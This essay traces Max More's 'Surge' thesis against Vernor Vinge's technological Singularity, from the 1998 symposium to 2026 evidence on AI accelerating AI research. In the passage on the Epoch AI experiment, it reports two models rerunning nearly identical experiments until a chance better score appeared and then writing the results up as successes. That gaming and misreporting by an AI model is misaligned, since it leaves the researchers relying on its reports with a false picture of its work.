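# Max More's Surge thesis: fast but continuous progress instead of a Singularity

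## The 1998 debate on Vinge's Singularity and More's answer to it

The Surge thesis is a forecast about how fast technology will change the world once machines can think as well as people. The philosopher Max More proposed it in 1998 as an alternative to the technological Singularity, the break in history that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected soon after the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. More shared much of Vinge's view. He had no doubt that human-level AI, a machine that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work, would eventually come, and he expected progress to accelerate and transform human life. But he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity," with no sudden break.

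When More questioned the Singularity, he was president of the Extropy Institute and was disagreeing with many of its members, who expected one. Around 1990 he had co-founded the Extropian movement, a branch of transhumanism, which is the view that people should use science and technology to outgrow the limits of the human body and mind. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve, and Extropians as people who seek to increase it. The press found them odd, and McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper the Observer, described libertarians who wanted to be immortal and to privatise the oceans. The Extropians did much of their arguing on an email list, where More (2000), in *Re: extropian enemies lists*, wrote that Extropians may expect a Singularity "but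 need not".

### Vinge's claim and the argument behind it

In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might merge so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman, which Vinge called intelligence amplification, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain.

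Vinge expected rapid change by analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt only as fast as natural selection, which tests each change in the world itself. Humans can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such simulations even faster would outpace humans as humans had outpaced animals, and would use some of that ability to make yet smarter minds on a shorter time scale. The old rules might go "perhaps in the blink of an eye". When he asked what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event, he could offer only analogies, such as the rise of humankind.

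The statistician I. J. Good set out the runaway part of this argument in 1965, before Vinge did. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes Good at length in *The Singularity* and takes his reasoning as the basic argument for a Singularity. Suppose someone builds a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine can design better machines than people can. Those machines can design better ones still, and human intelligence falls far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

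The argument leaves open two questions that matter for More. First, it doesn't specify how quickly the explosion would happen. If each generation of machines took a decade to design the next, the explosion would look from the outside like ordinary progress, only faster. Second, it starts with a machine already far above human level, so it doesn't cover the step up from human-level AI. Vinge addressed that step by remarking that if people can build a machine equal to themselves, there is "little doubt" that they can build more intelligent ones "shortly thereafter".

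More uses several terms from the debate throughout his writing on the subject. A superintelligence is an intellect far more capable than any human, not just faster. A hard takeoff is a very fast transition to superintelligence, while a soft takeoff takes years or decades. Vinge also distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that is qualitatively better. As an example, he imagined a dog's mind running very fast and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

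The word "singularity" is misleading because in mathematics it suggests a quantity going to infinity. Anders Sandberg, who surveys growth models in More and Vita-More's *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), uses the equation dX/dt = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge and g is a constant. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential, so X doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. If φ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last (half as long if φ is 2), and X reaches infinity at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. In his reply to the 1998 comments, Vinge wrote that nothing need become infinite and that he had meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails.

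### Hanson's symposium

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that nobody examined the idea properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explained that his solution was to have everyone discuss Vinge's version of it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998) gave the limit as 1,500 words each and reported on 17 August that thirteen people had responded. They were Gregory Benford, Nick Bostrom, David Brin, Damien Broderick, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson himself, Peter McCluskey, More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Vinge replied to each, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians list.

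Good was also invited, as were the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec and the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian, but none of them contributed. More's case rested heavily on economics, and Hanson was left as the economist in the debate.

Bostrom, a philosopher, did the most to clarify what the participants were arguing about. He found that people used "the singularity" to mean at least three different things. The first, verticality, is a point at which technology starts to develop extremely fast. The second, superintelligence, is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. The third, unpredictability, is a point beyond which nobody can foresee anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom wrote that Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but that they need not occur together, and that it was unclear whether a world with only two of them would have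 had a Singularity.

Most of the commentators criticized unpredictability, Vinge's claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Vinge himself noted that in earlier conversations people had usually doubted instead that anyone could build a human-equivalent mind. Bostrom, Hanson and Nielsen all argued that people could work out a fair amount about superhumans in advance. Max More did not address that question and criticized verticality instead.

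### What More granted and what he denied

More doubted two assumptions in Vinge's scenario. The first is that superintelligence will follow human-level AI "quickly and almost automatically". The second, which he doubted more strongly, is that once greater-than-human intelligence exists, everything will change within hours, days or at most a few weeks, and the old rules will stop applying.

More argued that a faster mind is not necessarily better, and that even a superintelligence has to work through people, companies and physical equipment, which move at their own pace. He thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take "years or decades or even centuries". He added that this would be quick by historical standards but not a discontinuity.

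More agreed that weak superhumanity would probably follow easily from human-level AI, since it required only faster processing, and that superintelligence should make the next improvement easier. He looked forward to becoming superintelligent himself. In Bostrom's terms, More accepted superintelligence and disputed only when it would arrive and how great its impact would be, which are both matters of verticality. He offered no argument about unpredictability, but he clearly assumed that the future was foreseeable in outline, since he predicted that superintelligences would need money and partners like everybody else.

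The two doubts do not depend on each other. More wrote, "Even if superintelligence appears discontinuously, the effects on the world will be continuous," so he could be wrong about how minds improve and still expect a Surge. Vinge's timescale of a month or two requires both of the assumptions More doubted. This makes More's position stronger than it first looks, but also vaguer. He gave no growth rate or date for the Surge, and "more gradual than Vinge suggests" could mean anything from a couple of years to a century. He also hedged, closing with a promise to tighten his seatbelt and stay on good terms with computers.

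### More among the other commentators

Hanson's position was the closest to More's. He too disputed the timing, arguing that making a mind smarter gets harder as the easy improvements run out. In a separate paper that June, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had argued that the world economy has a slow and a fast mode of growth, and that on past trends the switch to the fast one was roughly another century and a half away. A new technology might bring the switch forward, but only if it raised the returns on investment by a very large amount.

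Chislenko, an AI theorist, had once been excited by a graph that pointed to a turning point in 2030. By 1998 he no longer believed in any single event after which development would speed up without limit. He expected periods of increasingly fast growth in many areas, too fast for unaided people to follow, which is close to More's Surge. Benford, a physicist and novelist, held that a "resistive term" can always tame a singularity, because nothing works perfectly. Sandberg looked at diffusion, the spread of a technology from its invention to wide and effective use, and concluded that a small group would find it very hard to get far ahead of everyone else in every field. More was therefore less isolated than his closing line suggests, although no one else based their whole argument on speed.

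Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, took the position furthest from More's. His comment presented the Singularity as something that happens to every civilisation that does not destroy itself first. Vinge summed up this case as "darn near inevitable", adding that he found it attractive but distrusted the feeling. Yudkowsky allowed for a slow opening phase that might last a generation, but he thought the final stage, in which machines rewrite themselves, could take a fraction of a second. He still took More seriously. In *Human AI to superhuman*, a message to the list on 7 September, Yudkowsky (1998) called the doubt about moving from human-level AI to superintelligence "the best objection raised".

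Vinge's answer to More is a little disappointing, because most of it discusses a possibility that More had already dismissed, that human-level AI never arrives. Vinge imagined a law by which the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each equal improvement requires multiplying the hardware by the same factor again. He wrote two sentences about the speed of the transition, in which he referred to his earlier reasons for thinking it would be "superfast" and said he hoped for a soft takeoff because it would be much safer.

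In a post to the list on 15 September 1998, Vinge called it foolish to bet but ranked the scenarios from most to least probable. He put first a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems, in which great numbers of small computing processes work together. Second was no Singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea of humans and machines merging into one global organism, which Vinge thought would probably bring a very gentle takeoff. In his comment, More named the integration of human and machine as the most likely path to superintelligence. Their disagreement about speed was therefore partly about whether machines would advance by themselves, as in the scenario Vinge ranked first, or together with people, as More thought most likely.

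Hanson ended the exercise frustrated. On 16 September he complained that Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were not part of Vinge's concept of the Singularity, and that Vinge would not elaborate on them or defend them. The complaint has some merit. In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two statements: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and it would bring forms of progress that are harder to understand than those of the past. Neither statement includes a timescale of weeks or months, and More could have accepted the first, except perhaps for the word "few". More was criticizing the position Vinge took in 1993.

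### More's texts on the Surge

More came back to the subject several times over the next 27 years, and the texts are easy to confuse.

- 1998: More's comment for Hanson's symposium, online by 17 August. The later reprint gives its title as "Singularity Meets Economy".
- 26 February 2002: a dialogue with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, More and Kurzweil's *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002).
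- 21 June 2009: More's blog post *Singularity and Surge Scenarios* (2009), which sets out five levels of change and puts the Surge one level below the Singularity.
- 2013: the reprint of the symposium in the anthology that More and Vita-More edited. It has eight of the thirteen comments, without those of Benford, McCluskey, Porter, Sullivan and Yudkowsky. A note dates the original publication to 2000, in the magazine Extropy Online, but More's text is that of 1998 apart from small matters of punctuation.
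- 2025: two essays in More's newsletter *Extropic Thoughts*, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" (22 June) and "The Non-Singular Singularity" (24 August).

Web searches, including of the Extropians list, found no 1990s essay called "Singularity and Surge" and no use of "Surge" by More before the 1998 comment. The searches did not cover every message in the archive, so an earlier use may still turn up. The label also seems to have taken time to become established. In February 2001 More told the list he was "something of a Singularity skeptic" who expected "a powerful swell, rather than a sudden spike". In *That swell spike*, Broderick (2001) replied the same day that the difference might be one of scale, since a swell that people can ride as they live through it will still look like a spike on any graph that covers more than a century.

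## First premise: human-level AI need not lead quickly to superintelligence

Max More expected faster hardware to bring weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, with little extra effort. He doubted that strong superhumanity would follow, because a faster mind of the same kind keeps the same limits. Vinge had made this point himself with an imaginary sped-up dog, and More added that the dog still couldn't play chess, solve differential equations or direct a movie. A sped-up human would likewise have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning.

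A human-level AI that thought faster than people would still need to run experiments and wait for the results, and it would need the cooperation of slower minds. More expected a few such AIs to make little difference to the world. He thought millions of them working together would bring swift improvements, but not a radical break.

More then pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not used it to raise their own intelligence to a higher level. He saw no reason why AIs should do better. One AI may think much faster than one human, but a community of humans can keep up by dividing the work. In his view, humans and AIs alike lack a fundamentally better idea of what intelligence is, and thinking faster doesn't supply one. He therefore gave a wide range, from years to centuries, for how long enormous improvements might take.

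The step about dividing the work is the weakest. Dividing work helps when a problem has independent parts. When each thought depends on the one before, a thousand people finish no sooner than one, but a mind a thousand times faster still finishes sooner. AIs can also divide work, since anyone with enough hardware can copy them. The argument about waiting is much stronger and can be quantified.

### How much speed alone can buy

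Suppose, for illustration, that thinking takes up 90% of a research project and waiting for experiments takes up 10%. If a machine does the thinking 1,000 times faster, the project needs 0.1 + 0.9/1,000 = 0.1009 of its original time, so it runs about 9.9 times faster. A ten-year project would take about a year, with a little over three days spent thinking and the rest waiting. Even infinitely fast thinking could make the project only ten times faster.

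The answer depends heavily on the 90%:

| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up of the whole project | Time for a ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 5 years |
| 90% | 9.9 times | 1 year |
| 99% | 91 times | 40 days |
| 99.9% | 500 times | 7 days |

A thousandfold increase in speed gives something like More's Surge if it applies to 90% of the work, and something like Vinge's "month or two" if it applies to 99%. Neither More nor Vinge estimated this share.

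The share of research time spent on experiments doesn't have to stay fixed either. To a mind running 1,000 times faster, a one-day experiment would feel like a wait of almost three years, so such a mind would have good reason to redesign the work. It could think harder about which experiments to run, replace some with simulations and run the rest in parallel. Vinge's original argument from simulation was similar. It's a good reply to More, though a simulation is only as good as the knowledge that went into it, and much of that knowledge comes from experiments. In AI research the experiments are mostly computer runs, so the wait depends on how many chips the researchers have.

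Hanson gave a reason to expect slow progress even if nobody had to wait for anything: people usually make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. Some people, he wrote, instead imagine an engineer that redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, over and over, with each round as hard as the last. Intelligence does explode on that assumption. But schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls off. In Hanson's best example, computers had made engineers effectively smarter for decades, yet Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had not sped up because design problems had also become harder.

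### Yudkowsky's reply

Vinge hardly answered this part of More's comment, but Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, answered it at length. He argued that a machine with every human ability would be above the human level, because it would also have a computer's speed and precision and access to its own code. He imagined merging the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten him the year before, to produce a Kasparov who could wonder how to get a queen to some square and examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. A machine programmer might have the equivalent of a visual cortex for code and perceive a program as directly as people perceive shapes. It would program better than the people who built it, and could use that skill on itself. Yudkowsky was picturing a mind with new senses, not just More's faster human, so the example of the dog doesn't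 apply.

He also disputed More's use of the human record as evidence. People have not raised their own intelligence, he argued, but they have never been able to rewire their brains. A genetically controlled process does the wiring, and it is far less intelligent than a human. The failure of cognitive scientists to improve themselves is therefore weak evidence about a mind that can edit itself. This seems right, but More could have answered that people have had full access to the code of AI programs since the 1950s, and that these human-level minds still took some seventy years to reach the systems of 2026.

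Yudkowsky described self-improvement as a loop between hardware power, efficiency (how much intelligence a program gets out of its hardware) and intelligence. A more intelligent program can make itself more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. If each gain produces another at least as large, intelligence keeps climbing, and if the gains shrink, the process stalls. He expected a stall at the stage where a program can tune its existing parts but does not understand its own architecture well enough to invent new ones. EURISKO, an earlier program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had stalled at about that point. Once a program got past this stage, Yudkowsky expected its intelligence to rise sharply, starting below the human level and rapidly passing it.

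Yudkowsky repeatedly acknowledged that More could be right, and he called his own claim that architecture was the last bottleneck "just a guess". All humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mark a bottleneck that every mind runs into. A machine might also reach the human level with barely enough hardware and stay there for years, through two or three doublings of computing power. Yudkowsky thought such a stall could last ten years at most, which is within More's range of "years or decades". They could therefore have agreed on a date for superintelligence and still disagreed about the path to it, with More expecting steady progress and Yudkowsky expecting a stall followed by a sudden jump.

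AI's development fits neither account very well. In his reply to More, Vinge proposed that the world was probably heading for a Singularity if the builders of very powerful systems turned from conventional software engineering to non-deterministic, biological methods. They did turn to such methods, and modern AI systems are neural networks that learn from data. Their abilities depend on billions of learned numbers that nobody wrote or fully understands. By Vinge's test, this is evidence for superintelligence, but it undercuts Yudkowsky's mechanism, because a system that can read its own code learns much less about itself than he assumed.

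### Harder problems against more researchers

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, developed More's and Hanson's doubts into a full case. Like More, he granted for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputed the assumptions about growth after that point. He compared research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Each billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty new drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies devoted more people and money to the work. Thorstad argued that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so giving them to machines would not remove it.

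More argued that bottlenecks also limit how much an AI program can speed up. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm gets at most ten times faster. He also noted that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

That last argument depends on how progress is measured. A fixed gain in chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad's target is also more extreme than More's, since Thorstad was arguing against the claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He allowed that falling productivity may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Building a machine somewhat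 better than the best AI researchers might require going only that far.

The case that human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence can now rest on a growing number of AI systems doing research, rather than on a single machine that redesigns itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that AI's research effort grows about 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by about 4%. AI's effort grows this fast because each year a model of given ability takes a tenth as much computing power to run, and the computing power for running models grows two and a half times. This makes little difference while AI contributes a small share of the total. But if AI ever matches human effort and the trend holds, total effort grows about thirteenfold in the following year.

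By Thorstad's own semiconductor figures, a workforce that grows 25-fold could make up in one year for 43 years of falling productivity. This comparison overstates the case for an intelligence explosion, because copies of one model will tend to have the same ideas and will compete for the same chips, and the trends can't continue forever. Still, the sceptic has to show that the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the number of researchers.

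Forethought concludes that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. That is extremely fast, but not as fast as Vinge expected. Forethought also expects mathematics and computer science to speed up more than particle physics or drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. Max More could have accepted much of this.

### AI as an AI researcher

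By late 2026 AI was already doing part of the work of improving AI, so some of these arguments could be checked against evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got unusual access to Anthropic, although the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) lists as a central conclusion that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. This finding counts against Hanson and Thorstad, at least for now.

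In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Because of this estimate, they brought their forecasts forward sharply. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. More and Hanson doubted that such acceleration would compound.

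AI has done much worse in tests of whether it can come up with new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a new training technique. The researchers compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, then wrote up their results as if they were successes. Newer models that probably knew the human paper from their training data still did not fully match its technique. One experiment with one target technique is weak evidence, and Owen and Bye stress that models had improved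 greatly within a year.

AI does much better when the goal is clear and a computer can check the result. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those who worked with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with an older model, Opus 4.6. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI method that wrote a piece of low-level code that ran more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who had set the task said its strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

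Max More would recognise this pattern, since faster work has come before better ideas. He expected speed to make no major difference without better ideas, but if METR is right, AI that is still poor at original research has already nearly doubled the pace at one leading company.

There is no sign yet of Yudkowsky's plateau and sudden jump. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives METR's figures for the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that the best models complete half the time. That length was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. The figures rise steeply without a break, although Yudkowsky's jump could still come later.

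### Mathematics and the missing starting line

Mathematics should be close to the best case for a fast mind, because it needs few experiments and people or computers can check a proof. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. That counts against More's expectation that a machine of roughly human quality would struggle with long chains of reasoning. Later models have gone further. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a new record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

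Scores like these don't show how long a machine takes to overtake people, but science exams give a rough idea. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the best models of early 2023 did little better than guess on hard science questions, and by March 2025 the best ones outscored experts with PhDs. Two years is many times longer than Vinge's month or two, and near the low end of More's "years". An exam tests far fewer skills than a profession requires, though. Human researchers with growing budgets also drove much of the improvement, so the two years don't measure how fast an AI improves itself.

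GPT-6 Astra does less well at software engineering, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 beats it. The best models of late 2026 are also still unimpressive at ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best models scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two newest, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

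This unevenness makes it hard to judge whether More or Vinge is right, because both measure the transition to superintelligence from the arrival of human-level AI. If that means matching people across the whole range of intellectual work, it hasn't arrived yet. By the time the last weak skill catches up, the machine will be far ahead in most of the others. Superintelligence will then follow almost at once, and More's first doubt will look mistaken even if the whole process took decades. If the transition began with the first superhuman skill, such as Deep Blue's chess in 1997, it has already lasted almost thirty years and More is clearly right. Yudkowsky saw part of the problem in 1998 when he placed human-equivalent AI well past the human level.

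A fairer test would measure the time between two specific abilities. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the same transition would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

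## Second premise: institutions and physical work slow the effects of superintelligence

Even if AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in a year or two, Max More would still expect a Surge, because his stronger doubt is about how quickly a superintelligence could change the world. He wrote in 1998 that the idea of it transforming everything overnight "comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist".

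### What a superintelligence would have to wait for

More argued that a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, corporations and other machines to change the world drastically. Most of its partners would be large organisations slower than itself, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. As it became part of the economy, it would make other processes faster and speed up the whole economy "fractionally". He concluded that the old rules would not disappear overnight "or even within years".

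Max More thought the size of the effect would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. He thought one or a few would do little to speed up the economy, and would matter less than billions of people with augmented minds working in companies with good software. If superintelligence came from joining humans with machines, the route he thought most likely, it could spread quickly and bring faster change, though still not a Singularity.

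The condition about numbers now looks easy to meet. If a superintelligence is a program, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Money also looks like less of an obstacle, since the owner would probably be a company with billions of dollars. The remaining obstacles are cooperation and construction.

More allowed two exceptions. Purely intellectual advances "may be less constrained", and physical change could come quickly if "full-blown nanotechnology and robotics" arrived before superintelligence. The Extropians used "nanotechnology" to mean machines that build things molecule by molecule. The first exception covers AI's recent results in mathematics. It also covers more than it did in 1998, because much more of the world runs on software, and a company can send a better program to a billion phones without building anything.

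More's critics thought the second exception would apply whichever technology came first. Bostrom wrote in the symposium that a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI to become able to create "rapid infrastructure", such as nanotechnology. He also thought a superintelligence could start again from nothing, which people overlooked when they imagined it altering the existing world. Programmers patch old code because they lack the time and patience to rewrite it, he argued, but a superintelligence doesn't get bored. Benford had written that anyone who raced ahead would still depend on the rest of humanity for physical power. Vinge replied that superhumans would plausibly "soon have their own infrastructure" and not depend much on those who stayed behind.

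If Vinge is right, More's argument fails, because a superintelligence with its own factories doesn't need partners. But somebody has to build the first of those factories with existing tools, which belong to people. How long that takes depends on how hard nanotechnology is, and Yudkowsky admitted on the list that he had only a good amateur's grasp of the subject.

Robots could also supply the infrastructure, without any molecular machines. Forethought has written about an "industrial explosion", in which AI-controlled robots build factories that make more robots. Suppose there are a million robots and their number doubles every year. After twelve years there would be about four billion, roughly the number of human workers today. That would be far faster than any economic growth on record, but it would still be continuous and take more than a decade, much as More predicted. If the robots doubled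 every month instead, the same growth would take one year. Even at that rate, the month or two Vinge had in mind would allow only one or two doublings.

Forethought's forecast of a century of progress in under a decade includes both kinds of change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the last century's achievements, starting with scientific ideas such as quantum theory, the structure of DNA and the theory of computation. More's first exception would cover many of these, but not the work of turning them into products that people use.

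### Computers and electric motors

More's main historical example was the computer. He wrote in 1998 that businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity had begun to improve only in the last few years, as companies redesigned their processes around the machines. The economist Brad DeLong gives similar dates in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, an essay on AI. He recalls the economist Robert Solow's 1987 joke that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and he places the gains in the late 1990s.

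Electricity took longer. DeLong cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that American factories took nearly half a century to reorganise around electric power after the invention of the dynamo, or electric generator, in the 1870s. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that owners could not profitably replace "still serviceable" plants designed for steam and water power. At first they replaced the steam engine with electric power but kept the rest of the central system for driving the machines. Factories did not start to adopt "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor, until the 1920s.

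The eventual gains were large and broad. David found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of American manufacturing between the 1910s and the 1920s. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright attribute this to the spread of a general purpose technology, one useful across most of the economy. They thought computers might lead to a similar period of rapid growth.

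Electrification supports More's claim about the delay, and the 1920s look like a small Surge. But old equipment holds back only the companies that own it. A new company with no steam-age factory could give each machine its own electric motor from the start, so the length of the delay depends partly on how quickly new companies replace old ones.

The computer example is less secure. Eli Dourado argues in *Heretical Thoughts on AI* that productivity grew faster from 1995 to 2005 arguably because China opened its economy, and that growth since then has been dismal despite smartphones. If so, computers had a small effect on productivity rather than a delayed one. That would weaken More's case as well as Vinge's, since More expected the gains to arrive eventually. Two examples are also not enough to estimate how long superintelligence would take to have its effects, and neither dynamos nor early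 computers could help their owners redesign a factory, as a superintelligence might.

### Why cheaper thinking may not speed up growth

In his contribution to the symposium, Hanson made a different economic argument for slow effects. If minds become smarter or faster, some kinds of production become cheaper. That raises output once, but doesn't make it grow faster from then on.

For example, if better thinking cut all costs by a fifth in an economy growing by 2% a year, the same resources would produce 25% more. That would put the economy about eleven years ahead of where it would have been, but it would still grow by 2% a year afterwards. If companies took a decade to adopt the improvement, growth would be about 4.3% a year during that decade and then return to 2%.

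It would be hard for one technology to cut all costs by even a fifth. In his paper on economic growth, Hanson pointed out that most production needs many inputs, including land, energy, specialised labour, legal rulings and regulatory approval. If one input improves much faster than the others, the others become bottlenecks. He wrote that free electricity generation would have only a minor effect in the short term, because most of what consumers pay is for delivery. Competition also uses up some of the gain, because investors race to be first with each profitable project and start it as soon as it is barely worth doing. Hanson therefore thought that a technology could cause very fast growth only if it improved almost every form of capital, which for him included human skills.

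Computers didn't meet that condition, but superintelligence might come close. By Hanson's figures, equipment and other non-human capital earn about a third of all income, and people earn the other two-thirds. AI that could do everything people do, with robots for the manual work, would therefore affect the largest input in the economy. It could also keep making improvements, so the gains would be repeated instead of happening once. Hanson's argument is strong if superintelligence is just a very good adviser, but weaker if it can replace most workers. Land, energy and regulatory approval would still be bottlenecks.

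### Brakes on adoption

In their 2002 dialogue, More and Kurzweil argued about how much people and organisations would slow progress. More, who had helped businesses deal with change, gave the example of customer relationship management software, which keeps track of a company's dealings with its customers. Projects to introduce it often failed, he said, even though the software worked, because companies planned poorly and didn't change their processes or their employees' incentives to fit. He called such psychological and cultural factors "future shock absorbers". He had no way to model them and guessed that they might delay the transition by a couple of years, or perhaps by twenty.

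Kurzweil replied that adoption times, measured from a technology's invention to its use by a quarter of Americans, were shrinking. Sandberg had noticed the same trend in 1998, when mobile phones were common in Sweden but Swedes still called them the "yuppie's teddy bear", a name from the 1980s, when almost only the rich had one. Max More mostly agreed, but pointed to fuel cells, which were decades old and still not a major source of energy.

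Kurzweil's measure counts how many people have a technology, not how much they get out of it. A company can buy customer-management software in a week and still fail to use it well, so adoption can speed up while the problem More describes remains.

Kurzweil also compared cultural resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. He said that some farmers still plough with oxen, and this hasn't slowed Intel down. But Intel doesn't need anything from those farmers, while a drug company can't sell a new drug without its regulator's approval.

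*Singularity and Surge Scenarios* (2009) lists further brakes, including cognitive biases, organisational inertia, sunk costs (money already spent on older equipment), opposition from activists, and regulation, such as that of nuclear power in the United States. More returned to the theme in his June 2025 essay "Putting Brakes on the Singularity". According to Prisco's *A conversation with Max More*, More still thinks that regulation and culture often make adoption follow a slow S-curve, with a gradual start, a steep middle and a levelling-off.

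Vinge had already answered two items on the 2009 list. In reply to Sandberg, he predicted "throw-away" infrastructure, so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old kind. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (More 2024) reprints part of a 1997 interview in which Vinge said that laws and public disapproval could not prevent a Singularity, because the technology would give its users such an advantage that "the law passers and the abstainers will be the losers".

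American nuclear power doesn't refute Vinge, because the country could burn coal and gas instead, whereas a country that gave up superintelligence would have no substitute. More himself said in 2002 that any derailing of progress was likely to be "temporary and local". Regulation in one country is therefore weak evidence that the whole world will change slowly, although it could matter a great deal to that country's residents. Vinge expected something like a Third World scattered through rich and poor countries alike, perhaps city block by city block.

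In the 1998 list discussion, Hal Finney, one of the Extropians, suggested that laboratories would produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. He called the result "social shear", with some people pushing ahead while others held back, and warned that shear strain often ends catastrophically. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could implement, and that the rate at which society absorbed change had long limited growth. If he was right, a superintelligence's many new ideas would mostly add to the backlog of unused ones, unless it also put them into practice.

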